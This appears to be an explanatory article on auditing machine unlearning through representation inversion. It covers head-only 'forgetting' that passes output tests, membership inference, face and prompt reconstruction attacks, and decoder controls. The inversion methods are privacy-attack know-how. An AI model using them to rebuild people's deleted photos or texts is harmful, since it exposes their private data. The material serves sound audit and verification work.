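# Using representation inversion to verify machine unlearning and information removal

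## What unlearning and inversion are, and why outputs are not enough

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that chosen data or knowledge no longer affects it, ideally with much less computation than retraining. Inversion reconstructs an input, training record or fact from the numbers inside a model, so it can help verify unlearning. If someone can still rebuild a deleted photograph from the weights, the deletion failed, even if the model no longer recognises the photograph.

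People who have asked a company to delete their data have an interest in such a check. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives them a right to erasure, and Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning*, point to similar laws in California and Canada. Deleting a row from a database does not change any model that has already trained on it. The person who asked can rarely look inside that model, and Li and colleagues note that a provider might cheat for reasons such as saving computation or avoiding a loss of accuracy. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of verification methods, therefore distinguish the data owner who makes the request, the provider who claims to have met it and the auditor who checks. The data owner needs evidence about the particular records they asked to have deleted.

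Developers who want to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, are instead targeting an ability. The model may have learned it from thousands of individually harmless documents, so it can be hard even to say which data to remove. They also have to consider outsiders who have the weights. *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* (Jeon, Jeung et al., 2024) raises this concern about private data in openly released models such as Stable Diffusion and LLaMA, which many people download and train further. The concern applies at least as well to dangerous knowledge, because refusing to answer is a weak defence against someone who can edit the part of the model that refuses.

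### Layers, representations and the prediction head

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a vector of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on. A layer's representation of an input is the vector it computes for that input; "features" and "hidden activations" mean roughly the same thing. The final layer produces the output, which in a classifier is one score per class.

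For auditing, it helps to cut a classifier in two just before that final layer. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, write it as

f(x) = Wφ(x) + b

The feature extractor φ consists of the layers that turn the input x into the last representation. W and b form the prediction head. Each class has one row of weights in W and one constant in b, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. In ResNet-18, a standard image network, the head is a single linear layer and nearly all the computation happens in φ.

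### Exact and approximate unlearning

The forget set is the data, class or facts that the model is supposed to lose. The retain set is the rest of the training data, whose effect should stay. Exact unlearning requires the unlearning procedure to produce each possible model with the same probability as training from scratch on the retain set alone. The definition uses probabilities because training is random.

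Retraining meets this definition trivially, so the retrained model serves as the reference for success, but retraining takes a lot of compute. SISA reduces the compute needed by splitting the training data into shards and training a separate sub-model on each, so that a deletion request requires retraining only one sub-model. However, the developer has to set this up before training begins.

Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model and tries to get close. Take a classifier of cats, dogs and horses that has to lose cats:

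- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the forget set. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the error on a cat photo; ascent adjusts them to raise it, until the model stops answering "cat".
- Random relabelling gives each cat photo a wrong label, "dog" or "horse" at random, and trains on those for a while.
- Fine-tuning on retained data just continues training on dogs and horses, in the hope that the ability to recognise cats fades from disuse.

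Many named methods are variations on these. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage from the ascent. SalUn relabels at random but updates only the weights that matter most for the forget set. SCRUB uses distillation, training a student model to imitate the original model (the teacher) on the retain set and move away from it on the forget set. Influence-based methods estimate how much the deleted examples shifted the weights and subtract that estimate.

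A few approximate methods, called certified unlearning, come with a proof that, for any set S of possible models, the probability of ending up in S after unlearning is at most e^ε times the probability after retraining, plus a small δ. The same bound holds with unlearning and retraining swapped. Most of these proofs assume simple (convex) loss functions, and Jeon and colleagues consider the methods often impractical for large models. For most unlearning of deep networks, the evidence that it worked therefore comes from tests.

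Those tests can have a strict or loose target. In *Machine Unlearning*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) call unlearning strong when the model's internal parameters have almost the same distribution as they would after retraining, and weak when this is true only of its final outputs. They state that weak unlearning guarantees nothing about the model's internals.

### How a new head passes the usual tests

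An output-level test uses only a model's answers. Forget accuracy is the share of forget-set examples that the unlearned model still classifies correctly, and retain accuracy is the same for the retain set. If unlearning removes a whole class, forget accuracy should drop to about zero. If it removes only one person's cat photos, the target is the forget accuracy of a model retrained without those photos, because that model would still recognise most cats it had never seen.

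Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) defined the basic attack, in which the attacker trains a second model to detect how a classifier's predictions differ between its training inputs and other inputs. After successful unlearning, such an attack should do no better on the forget set than it does against a retrained model. Researchers disagree about when to use the test. Jeon and colleagues apply it to the removal of a whole class, while Gao and colleagues consider it irrelevant there and useful only when individuals want their data removed.

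A model can pass any of these tests without a change to its features. Suppose a cat photo has the representation (3, 1), and the head's weights are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". We then set the cat weights to (0, 0).

- Before: cat scores 1×3 + 0×1 = 3 and dog scores 0×3 + 1×1 = 1, so the answer is "cat".
- After: cat scores 0×3 + 0×1 = 0 and dog still scores 1, so the answer is "dog".

A dog photo with representation (1, 3) is classified as "dog" both before and after the change. Forget accuracy has fallen to zero and retain accuracy is unchanged, but the cat photo still produces (3, 1). Anyone can recover the cat classifier by restoring the old weights or training new ones. *FG-OrIU* (2026), a paper on repeated unlearning requests, gives this trick as its example of a trivial method.

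The trick also works on real networks. Gao and colleagues applied several unlearning methods to the head alone on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When they randomly relabelled one class, forget accuracy fell from 93.98% to zero, while retain accuracy fell from 93.98% to 93.39%. That was slightly better than the 92.93% retain accuracy when the same method could change the whole network. Jeon and colleagues froze the feature extractor and trained a new head to copy the original model's outputs, with the forgotten class's score set to minus infinity. This took 6.2 seconds and, of the six methods they compared, came closest to the retrained model on membership inference.

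Ordinary unlearning methods drift towards this cheat without anyone intending it. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) reports that several existing methods push the forgotten class's constant in the head below zero, a sign that part of their apparent forgetting is suppression at the last step. Gao and colleagues prove a related result for an idealised network in which all examples of a class share one representation. If the features stay fixed, a gradient-ascent objective makes the forgotten class's weights point directly away from that representation. Forget accuracy is then zero, even though the class's representation has not changed.

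Does it matter, if the outputs are right? For a model that nobody will ever touch again and that outsiders can only query, perhaps not much. For any other model, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, show how fragile the agreement is. Take an unlearned and a retrained model that give identical outputs on a set of examples, and train only their heads, for one gradient step, on one example xᵢ. The prediction for another example xⱼ then shifts by an amount proportional to the dot product φ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ), a measure of how similar the model's representations of the two examples are. If the two models arrange the examples differently, their dot products differ and so do their new predictions. Summed over all examples, and after dividing out the step size and the size of the error signal, the squared disagreement equals

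‖Φ₁Φ₁ᵀ − Φ₂Φ₂ᵀ‖²

where each row of Φ₁ or Φ₂ is one example's representation in one of the models, and ΦΦᵀ is therefore the table of all pairwise dot products. The two models stay in agreement after every such step only if these tables are the same. Matching outputs today say little about outputs after the next round of fine-tuning.

### Inversion and the tests it resembles

Inversion reconstructs an input, record or fact from a model's representations, weights or weight changes. The procedure that does this is called the decoder, and it can be a search or a trained network. Gradient inversion is a type of inversion that searches for the input whose training gradient matches an observed gradient or weight change. Inversion can also check concept erasure, which removes one attribute or concept from a model's representations or from what it can generate.

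Three other tests are easy to confuse with inversion. A probe is a small classifier trained on representations to predict one property the auditor chose in advance, such as whether an image shows a cat. It can score well even on a model retrained without cat images, because features learned from dogs and horses also help identify cats. Membership inference gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a record the auditor already holds was in the training data. A relearning test briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model and measures how fast it regains the lost ability. Unlike inversion, this changes the model under audit, and quick relearning can mean only that the model is good at learning related things.

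An inversion returns content, such as a face, a sentence or a name. A successful inversion is more informative than a probe's percentage score, but also easier to misread, because the decoder may have supplied some of the content from its own training. A failed inversion shows only that this kind of decoder could not extract the information, which may still be present. Usable information is what a decoder of a specified kind can extract, as opposed to everything that is mathematically present.

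### From privacy attack to unlearning check

Inversion began as an attack. An early version targeted a model that suggested doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The attacker knew a patient's dose and most of the patient's other details, tried every possible value of a genetic marker, and kept the most probable one. This works only when there are few values to try. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, extended the idea to faces. Their attack starts with a person's name and a face recognition model that reports its confidence, then adjusts the pixels of an image step by step to raise the model's confidence in that name. They then asked crowd workers to use the recovered image to pick the person out of a line-up. For the simplest of three models, skilled workers were right close to 95% of the time,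 and workers overall more than 80%.

Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020) used the inversion attack to check unlearning in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*. They trained a ResNet-18 on handwritten digits, removed the digit 3 in several ways, and tried to recover a 3 after each round of further training. Random relabelling made the recovered images useless almost at once. Fine-tuning on the other digits, which they call "naive retraining" although it does not start from scratch, left a somewhat recognisable 3 after ten passes through the data. In a separate experiment on individual photographs, membership inference stopped finding the deleted records after three passes of the same kind of fine-tuning. The data and the targets differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model can pass a membership inference test well before it passes an inversion test.

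The cat example exposes a weakness in this design. The attack works by increasing a class score, so it has access to the features only through the head. With the cat weights at zero, the search can raise the confidence in "cat" only by lowering the other scores, which does not steer it towards a picture of a cat. A failed class inversion may therefore reflect a changed head over intact features, which makes the good result for random relabelling somewhat suspect. Graves and colleagues warn that such attacks do not measure how much information a model retains. To test the features without relying on the head, an auditor has to start from the representations or the weights. Class inversion is also too coarse for a deletion request, as Xue and colleagues note, because it can show that a model retains the general appearance of a 3, but not whether it retains one person's handwriting.

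### Scoring a reconstruction

Graves and colleagues judged their images by eye, and chose the most 3-like ones, because they found no acceptable measure of recognisability. Image audits now commonly report two scores. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, starts from the mean squared difference between the pixels of the rebuilt image and the original (MSE). With L as the largest possible pixel value,

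PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(L² / MSE)

in decibels. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and the MSE is 0.01, the PSNR is 20; each tenfold drop in the error adds 10. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small patches of the two images by average brightness, contrast and pattern, and averages the results. Identical images score 1. Higher means closer on both scores, but neither measures identity. A face shifted by a few pixels can score badly and still be recognisable to anyone who knows the person, while a blurred average face can score decently and identify nobody.

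CKA, centered kernel alignment, compares two models instead of two images. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for asking whether separately trained networks represent data alike. Feed the same inputs to both models, put the representations in matrices X and Y with one row per input, and subtract each column's mean. Then

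CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and 1 means that the two models arrange the inputs in the same way, up to rotation and overall scale. In effect CKA compares the same tables of pairwise similarities that appear in Dolgova and colleagues' result, after centering. It gives most weight to the directions in which representations vary most. A difference confined to one class in a hundred may therefore barely move a score computed over the whole dataset, and an auditor who reports CKA should say which inputs went into it.

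## Stating what must be gone and what a reconstruction would prove

An inversion test can only refute a claim that someone has stated. Suppose a hospital trained a language model on its letters, and a patient, Anna, asks the hospital to remove her letter. If the hospital replies "We removed it", it could mean that the model now matches one trained without the letter. It could also mean that nobody can rebuild the letter from the model, that nobody can get Anna's diagnosis out of it, or that nobody can read some attribute, such as whether a patient is diabetic, from the model's representations. One model can satisfy some of these claims and violate others.

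Some providers make weaker claims than these. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, distinguishes between methods that aim to remove knowledge and methods that only suppress it, for instance by changing the prompt, the hidden states or the output scores. If the hospital promises only that a filter will keep the letter out of the model's answers, finding the letter in the weights does not make that promise false. The promise may still be too weak to meet Anna's request.

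### Four meanings of "removed"

Indistinguishability from a retrained model is a strict claim because, in its strong form, it covers the model's parameters and therefore everything that anyone could compute from them. But retraining removes only the documents that someone has listed, so the claim does not guarantee that the model has lost the information in them. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spider-Man from the training data and still get a model that draws something like Spider-Man. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) conflates matching a retrained model with removing knowledge. Its formal definition is retraining without the forget set, but its requests name entities, and the method should then remove the model's knowledge of them.

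The claim also concerns probabilities over many training runs, but the auditor has only one model. A reconstruction is evidence against the claim only if retrained models rarely yield one as good. Establishing this requires the statistical calibration described in a later section.

The claim that nobody can reconstruct a record applies to one particular letter and needs a threshold for how close a copy has to be. The claim that nobody can extract a fact covers Anna's diagnosis in any wording and any document. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes completion from extraction, a difference auditors easily miss. A model completes a text if it produces the second half word for word when given the first half. Extraction also requires proof that the text was in the training data.

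Both claims have an absolute form (nobody can rebuild the letter) and a relative form (nobody can rebuild it better than from a retrained model). A model that is indistinguishable from a retrained one always satisfies the relative form but can fail the absolute form badly, as an experiment by Liu and colleagues shows. They trained language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected passages of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) that each model could complete from the first 25. The model with 1.6 billion parameters could complete about 152,000 such passages. They then deleted the passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch.

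The new models still completed up to 40% of the passages when the deletion covered only exact copies. They completed about 1% when it covered every stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage. Every surviving passage the researchers looked up had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data, and under the strictest filter the survivors were increasingly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. These models satisfy the first claim perfectly, because they are the retrained reference, but they fail the absolute claim for up to 40% of the passages.

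The opposite failure is easy to produce. Overwriting all the weights with random numbers prevents anyone from extracting anything, but the resulting model looks nothing like a retrained one.

The definition of the forget set can therefore matter as much as the choice of decoder. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on many corrupted copies of a text that was new to them. Even a model with half a billion parameters learned to complete the original word for word when random tokens had replaced about half of each copy. A provider could delete every exact copy of a letter, keep corrupted ones, and truthfully say that the letter is not in the training data, even though the model might still reproduce it.

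### When an attribute is unreadable

The attribute claim has a precise version called linear guardedness. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it to mean that no linear predictor using the representation has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss. *LEACE* (2023), which describes a widely used erasure method of the same name, proves that this holds whenever the groups with and without the attribute have the same average representation. The proof uses the fact that, under a convex loss, replacing each example's representation with its group's average never raises a linear predictor's expected loss. If the two averages are equal, this replacement makes all examples look the same, so the predictor can only make a constant guess.

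This guarantee is narrower than it sounds. He and colleagues study chest X-rays that a hospital shares as embeddings, vectors that a model computed from the images, so that others can detect a collapsed lung. The hospital does not want to reveal who has a chest tube. Suppose that after erasure each embedding is a single number, and that there are ten patients:

- four with a collapsed lung and a tube, at −2
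- one with a collapsed lung and no tube, at −5
- one with a healthy lung and a tube, at 3
- four with healthy lungs and no tube, at 0

The average score is (4 × (−2) + 3) / 5 = −1 with a tube and (−5 + 4 × 0) / 5 = −1 without one, so no linear probe beats a constant guess. But anyone who knows the diagnosis can tell without error who has a tube, because among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a tube always score 3 higher.

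Real X-rays showed a milder version of this. After erasure with LEACE, an attack on the embeddings did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone, but He and colleagues could still detect chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. They also criticise a common audit, in which the hospital trains a linear probe on the erased embeddings and checks that it performs at chance. The probe performs at chance by construction on the data used to fit LEACE, so passing the audit on that data is no evidence about new patients.

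### Where a reconstruction comes from

If an auditor recovers all or part of Anna's letter from the unlearned model, the content could have come from three places.

One source of reconstructed details is the input. The auditor often obtains hidden states by running the disputed letter through the model, and those states describe the letter because the model has just processed it. Another source is the weights. If the auditor enters only Anna's name and the hidden states yield a rare diagnosis, the model probably stored it. The last source is the decoder. A decoder trained on other hospital letters can supply the greeting, the usual phrases and a common diagnosis whatever numbers it receives. He et al. use the term "imputation" for a simple case of this, guessing an attribute from an associated label. In the ten-patient example, someone who guesses "tube" for every collapsed lung and "no tube"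 for every healthy one is right eight times out of ten without seeing an embedding.

Reconstructed content is evidence that removal failed only if it came from the model's weights. To isolate that content, the auditor keeps the decoder fixed and changes one other factor at a time. Running the decoder without a representation, or with one from an unrelated text, shows what it can supply by itself. Running it on a retrained model's representation of the same input shows what the input and the decoder supply together. If the unlearned model yields clearly more than that, the excess probably comes from its weights.

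This affects how to interpret the audit by Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*. They ran texts through unlearned language models and trained linear probes to predict which texts belonged to the forget set. The probes succeeded after all the main unlearning algorithms they tested, on two benchmarks, one of invented author profiles and one of news articles and Harry Potter material. They also measured "residual knowledge", the information about forget-set membership that probes can decode from both the original and the unlearned model.

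However, both models process the same text, so any clue in the wording, such as a name or a topic, would also appear in that overlap. Running the same probe on a retrained model would show how much of the signal comes from such clues. Goel and colleagues find that residual knowledge correlates with vulnerability to known reconstruction attacks, which is some reason to think that the signal doesn't come only from the wording.

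### Language models preserve their input

For language models, there is a proof that the input alone can account for a perfect reconstruction. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, showed that the map from prompts to hidden states is almost surely injective, meaning that no two prompts share a representation. Write r(s; θ) for the final representation at the last token of prompt s, in a model with parameters θ. Then, with probability one,

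s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. The theorem has four conditions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer, the standard design for chatbots, in which each position uses only itself and earlier positions. Its vocabulary and maximum length are finite.
- Its components are real-analytic, which roughly means so smooth that a power series describes them near every point. Common choices such as softmax attention and the GELU activation function qualify.
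- The initial parameters come from a random distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their representations as a function of the parameters θ. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a plane. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing parameters that give the two prompts different representations. A random starting point therefore avoids the set where the representations collide with probability one. Gradient descent cannot map a region that has volume onto a set that has none, so training does not create collisions either. Because there are finitely many prompts, the result holds for all pairs at once.

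Real models store rounded numbers, which the idealised proof does not cover. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) notes that the guarantee also does not cover clipping, hard limits on parameters or low-precision training, all of which are common. The evidence from actual models is still strong. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no collisions. von Strauss found none in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but found a small number at 4 bits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem from hidden states to the model's output probabilities, with the same caveats.

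Injectivity guarantees that there is only one right answer, but not that anyone can compute it. For that, Nikolaou and colleagues give an algorithm called SIPIT. It needs the model and the hidden states at every position of one layer:

1. Start with an empty text, at the first position.
2. Pick a token from the vocabulary, append it to the text recovered so far, and run the model up to the chosen layer.
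3. Compare the new state at this position with the observed one. If they agree within a small tolerance, keep the token and go to the next position.
4. If they do not agree, try another token at the same position.

The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. Once the earlier tokens are right, only the correct next token can reproduce the next state. The search therefore needs at most T × |V| checks for a text of T tokens and a vocabulary of |V| tokens. It still works with noisy states if the noise is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidate states.

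Trying the whole vocabulary at every position would be slow, so SIPIT uses gradients to choose which order to try tokens in. It puts an adjustable vector in place of the unknown token, adjusts it to bring the predicted state closer to the observed one, and first tries the tokens whose embeddings are nearest to that vector. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with 3,890 seconds when it tried tokens in random order. A tenth of the prompts were random strings, and SIPIT has no trained language decoder that could fill gaps with plausible text.

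If an auditor feeds Anna's letter to a model retrained without it, SIPIT can still return the letter word for word, because the theorem applies to that model too. It would also work on a freshly initialised network. Recovering a text that the auditor has just put in therefore doesn't show that the model has retained it from training. A later section describes an experiment in which retrained models were also invertible. But because the letter can be recovered from its hidden states, a hospital that deletes the letter and keeps a cached copy of those states has, in effect, kept the letter.

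### Usable information depends on the decoder

If a transformer preserves its whole input, information is almost never gone from the representation in the mathematical sense, but it can be easier or harder to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with encrypted messages. In classical information theory, an intercepted message carries a lot of information about the enemy's plans because unlimited computation would decrypt it, but it may be worthless to a reader with limited computation.

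They therefore define information relative to a family V of predictors that the observer can use. Let X be the representation and Y the thing to recover, and let f[X](Y) be the probability that predictor f gives to the true answer after receiving X. Then

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log f[X](Y) that any f in V can reach

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

where ∅ means that the predictor receives no representation. Usable information, I_V, is how much the best available predictor improves when it gets the representation. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is bits.

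Suppose a representation consists of two random bits, and the attribute is 1 when they differ. The average representation is (½, ½) whether the attribute is 0 or 1, so by the theorem in *LEACE* a linear probe can only guess, and the usable information for linear probes is 0 bits. The same representation has 1 bit of usable information for a family of probes that includes a small neural network able to compare the two bits.

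If V contains every possible predictor, the definition reduces to classical mutual information. Adding predictors to V never raises the remaining uncertainty H_V(Y|X). Unlike classical information, usable information can also grow through computation, as when someone decrypts the message. A future decoder may therefore recover content from an erased representation that today's decoder cannot. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) found that a suitable nonlinear classifier could partly recover attributes such as gender after linear erasure, and even after earlier nonlinear methods.

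Whether inversion succeeds depends on compute as well as the type of decoder. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, reran SIPIT on GPT-2 and recovered all of 100 prompts exactly, at 0.65 seconds per token. They also tried a search that commits to a token only after its gradient steps are finished. It recovered 35% of ten-token prompts exactly with 600 steps and 100 candidate tokens per position, 66.9% with 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. An auditor who stopped at the smallest setting would have reported that most prompts could not be recovered exactly.

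Access to the model's states also matters. The theorem implies that the last token's state alone identifies the whole prompt, but SIPIT needs the states at all positions, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for recovering the prompt from the last state alone to future work. "We could not reconstruct the letter" therefore means little without details of the decoder, the access and the compute. A usable version might be: "A decoder with 100 million parameters, trained on 50,000 other letters, with access to every layer and 200 hours on one GPU, rebuilt no more of Anna's letter from this model than from a retrained one."

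The most powerful decoder available may not be the best choice for an audit. The error bound that Xu and colleagues prove for estimates of usable information gets looser as the family V becomes more complex, and tighter with more data. A large decoder fitted to a few dozen forget-set records can memorise them, so the auditor has to score it on records it was not trained on.

Usable information also gives a way to subtract what the auditor already had. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version, which measures what a representation Z adds about Y beyond another variable W:

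H_V(Y|W) − H_V(Y|W, Z)

If W contains the prompt and any labels the auditor knows, the difference is what the model contributed. Some of that contribution may come from processing the prompt well rather than from memory, because computation can create usable information. So the auditor still needs the comparison with a retrained model.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose each record is a point in the plane. All retained records lie on the horizontal axis, at points such as (1, 0), (2, 0) and (5, 0), and the forgotten record is (3, 4). A simple encoder keeps only the directions in which its training data vary, and the decoder rebuilds the point from what the encoder kept. The error is the distance between the rebuilt point and the original.

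The original model trained on all the records, so its encoder keeps both coordinates. The retrained model trained only on records on the horizontal axis, so its encoder keeps only the horizontal coordinate. When the auditor feeds in (3, 4), the retrained encoder outputs 3 and the decoder rebuilds (3, 0), an error of 4. If the provider made the unlearned model by changing only the prediction head, its encoder still keeps both coordinates, so the decoder rebuilds (3, 4) and the error is 0.

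The gap between 0 and 4 is evidence, even though the auditor supplied the record in both cases, because the input and decoding method were the same and only the encoders differed. Without the retrained model, the auditor could easily mistake the correct horizontal coordinate of the rebuilt point (3, 0) for a partial memory of the forgotten record. That coordinate comes from the input and from a direction learned on retained data.

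A perfect reconstruction of (3, 4) does not prove that the encoder stores that point. The same two-dimensional encoder would also rebuild (7, −2), which was never in the training data. The encoder instead keeps a vertical direction that, in this example, could have come only from the forgotten record. If the retained data also included a record at (2, 1), the retrained encoder would keep the vertical direction too, and both errors would be 0.

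At that point the test has no power to detect a failed removal, because it gives the same result whether or not the removal worked. The same happens whenever every encoder being compared is invertible, as with a language model that processes the forget text under SIPIT.

A restoration test on a real image model has a related problem. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee et al., 2026) fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and applied 12 unlearning methods to the class "bird". It then ran bird photos through the original model and each unlearned model, and pushed the unlearned model's bird-related features strongly towards the original's values. For most methods, the unlearned model went back to classifying the photos as "bird".

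Accuracy on birds also recovered in Jang and colleagues' reference model, which they had retrained from the pretrained checkpoint without bird photos. It rose from 0% to between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer. They conclude that features from pretraining survived, which is plausible because the model started from that checkpoint. But the bird signal came from the original model, so the auditor supplied part of the information that the test recovered. The test does separate some methods, since accuracy stayed at 0% for one that resets whole layers. A high score still cannot show that information from the bird photos used in fine-tuning remains, because a model fine-tuned without them scores just as high.

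The table below lists the minimum control needed to interpret a successful inversion under each claim. To interpret a failed inversion, the auditor also has to run the decoder on the original model, because the failure is evidence of removal only if the decoder could recover the content beforehand.

| Claim | What to invert | Minimum control |
|---|---|---|
| The model is indistinguishable from a retrained one | The weights, and the representations of the same forget-set inputs | The same decoder on several retrained models |
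| Nobody can reconstruct a record | The weights or weight changes, without the record as input | The same decoder on a retrained model, with the record kept out of the decoder's own training data |
| Nobody can extract a fact | Hidden states from prompts that omit the fact | The same prompts on a retrained model, and the decoder's guess from the prompt alone |
| Nobody can read an attribute | Erased representations of new examples | A guess from known labels alone, and a nonlinear decoder within each label group |

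## Rebuilding images from a classifier's features

A linear decoder could rebuild points in a plane, but image classifiers are nonlinear and discard detail. Many images can therefore have nearly the same representation, so an auditor needs a way to choose among them. The auditor can search over the pixels, search over the weights of an untrained network that outputs the image, or train a decoder on other images. In each case, x₀ is the forgotten image, φ is the network up to the layer under test, and φ₀ = φ(x₀) is the representation to invert.

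### Searching over pixels

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, start from random noise and adjust it until its representation matches the target. Leaving out a scaling constant, they minimise

‖φ(x) − φ₀‖² / ‖φ₀‖² + a · Σ x(i,j)⁶ + b · Σ [(x(i,j+1) − x(i,j))² + (x(i+1,j) − x(i,j))²]

where x(i,j) is the pixel in row i and column j, measured from the average brightness. The first term is the mismatch between the features. The term with weight a penalises extreme pixel values, and the term with weight b penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth images. The method needs no training data, but it does need the model's weights, because gradient descent has to pass the error back through the network to the pixels. It took about 6 seconds per image on a GPU of the time.

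Mahendran and Vedaldi tested inversion on a close copy of AlexNet, an early image classifier, using 100 photographs that the network had not trained on. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, were faithful but grew fuzzier in deeper layers. Those from the last layers contained recognisable parts in the wrong places, such as several copies of a flamingo. Because the photographs were not in the training set, a faithful reconstruction can show an auditor only that a layer preserves images in general.

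The experiment also shows why an auditor should report the feature mismatch along with the picture. With a weak smoothness penalty, the mismatch at the last layer averaged only 5.3% of the typical distance between two photographs' features, yet images from such searches barely looked natural. A large mismatch means the search failed, so the picture is not evidence about removal, while a small mismatch with the wrong picture means the layer gives very different images nearly the same representation.

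### Drawing with an untrained network

Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, drop the two penalties and let a convolutional network g draw the image from a fixed block of random noise z. They search over the weights w of this network:

w* = the w that minimises ‖φ(g(z; w)) − φ₀‖²

x* = g(z; w*)

The network's weights, about two million by default, start at random, and the auditor has to fit them again for every image. The network can eventually produce almost any image, including noise, but gradient descent reaches natural-looking images much sooner, so the result depends on the number of steps. When Ulyanov and colleagues restored a compressed cartoon image, the result was clean after 2,400 steps, but by 50,000 steps the network had also reproduced the compression artefacts. An auditor should set the number of steps in advance, using retained images, because choosing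 it after seeing the reconstructions would let them pick the most incriminating one.

The deep image prior suits audits because the drawing network is not pretrained on any data. It favours smooth regions and repeated textures, but it cannot supply a face on its own. Ulyanov and colleagues do not expect it to fill in a large missing part of a face. If a recognisable face appears, the information came from the target features. Those features may still carry it over from the photograph that the auditor put in, so the method rules out only one of the three possible origins of a reconstruction.

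### Training a decoder

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, train a decoder D on many images xᵢ and their features, by minimising

Σ ‖xᵢ − D(φ(xᵢ))‖²

Under squared error, the best possible output is the average of all images that share the representation. If a representation is equally compatible with a black and a white background, the decoder outputs a grey one. Blur therefore indicates which details the features don't determine. Each layer had its own decoder, and training took between 15 and 60 passes through ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. A trained decoder then took about 5 milliseconds per reconstruction. The method doesn't need gradients through the model, so an auditor who can obtain features but not weights can use it.

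These decoders recovered colours and rough object positions from AlexNet's top layers, while the pixel search recovered neither. The pixel search produced sharper pictures, but an auditor relying on it would have wrongly concluded that those layers discarded colour.

Trained decoders can also make the opposite error and add details that the features don't contain. Dosovitskiy and Brox computed simple features from greyscale images, so the features held no colour information, and trained decoders to output the colour originals. The decoders often made grass green and sky blue, and occasionally produced a wrong colour. Similarly, a decoder trained on faces can add plausible eyes and skin to almost any input.

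Decoders that produce sharper images can also invent more detail. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) notes that any natural-looking image that roughly fits a blurry prediction minimizes one of its training losses. *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* (2026) uses a diffusion decoder, which turns noise into an image step by step, guided by the features. The decoder was trained on unrelated photographs, and the paper presents its images as a test of coarse visual leakage rather than faithful pixel recovery.

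A trained decoder also complicates the comparison with a retrained model. Two networks can encode the same information in different coordinates, so a decoder trained on one will usually fail on the other. A fair comparison therefore requires training a new decoder for each model, using the same architecture, training images and compute, and excluding the forgotten images. The two search methods avoid this problem, as long as the auditor passes each candidate image through the encoder that produced the target features.

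### Which layer to invert

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference*, found that whether images become harder to rebuild with depth depends on the network's architecture. They studied systems in which a device runs the first layers of a network and sends the features to a server, and they trained decoders on separate images to see what the server could rebuild. They counted a reconstruction as high quality if its mean squared error was below 0.02.

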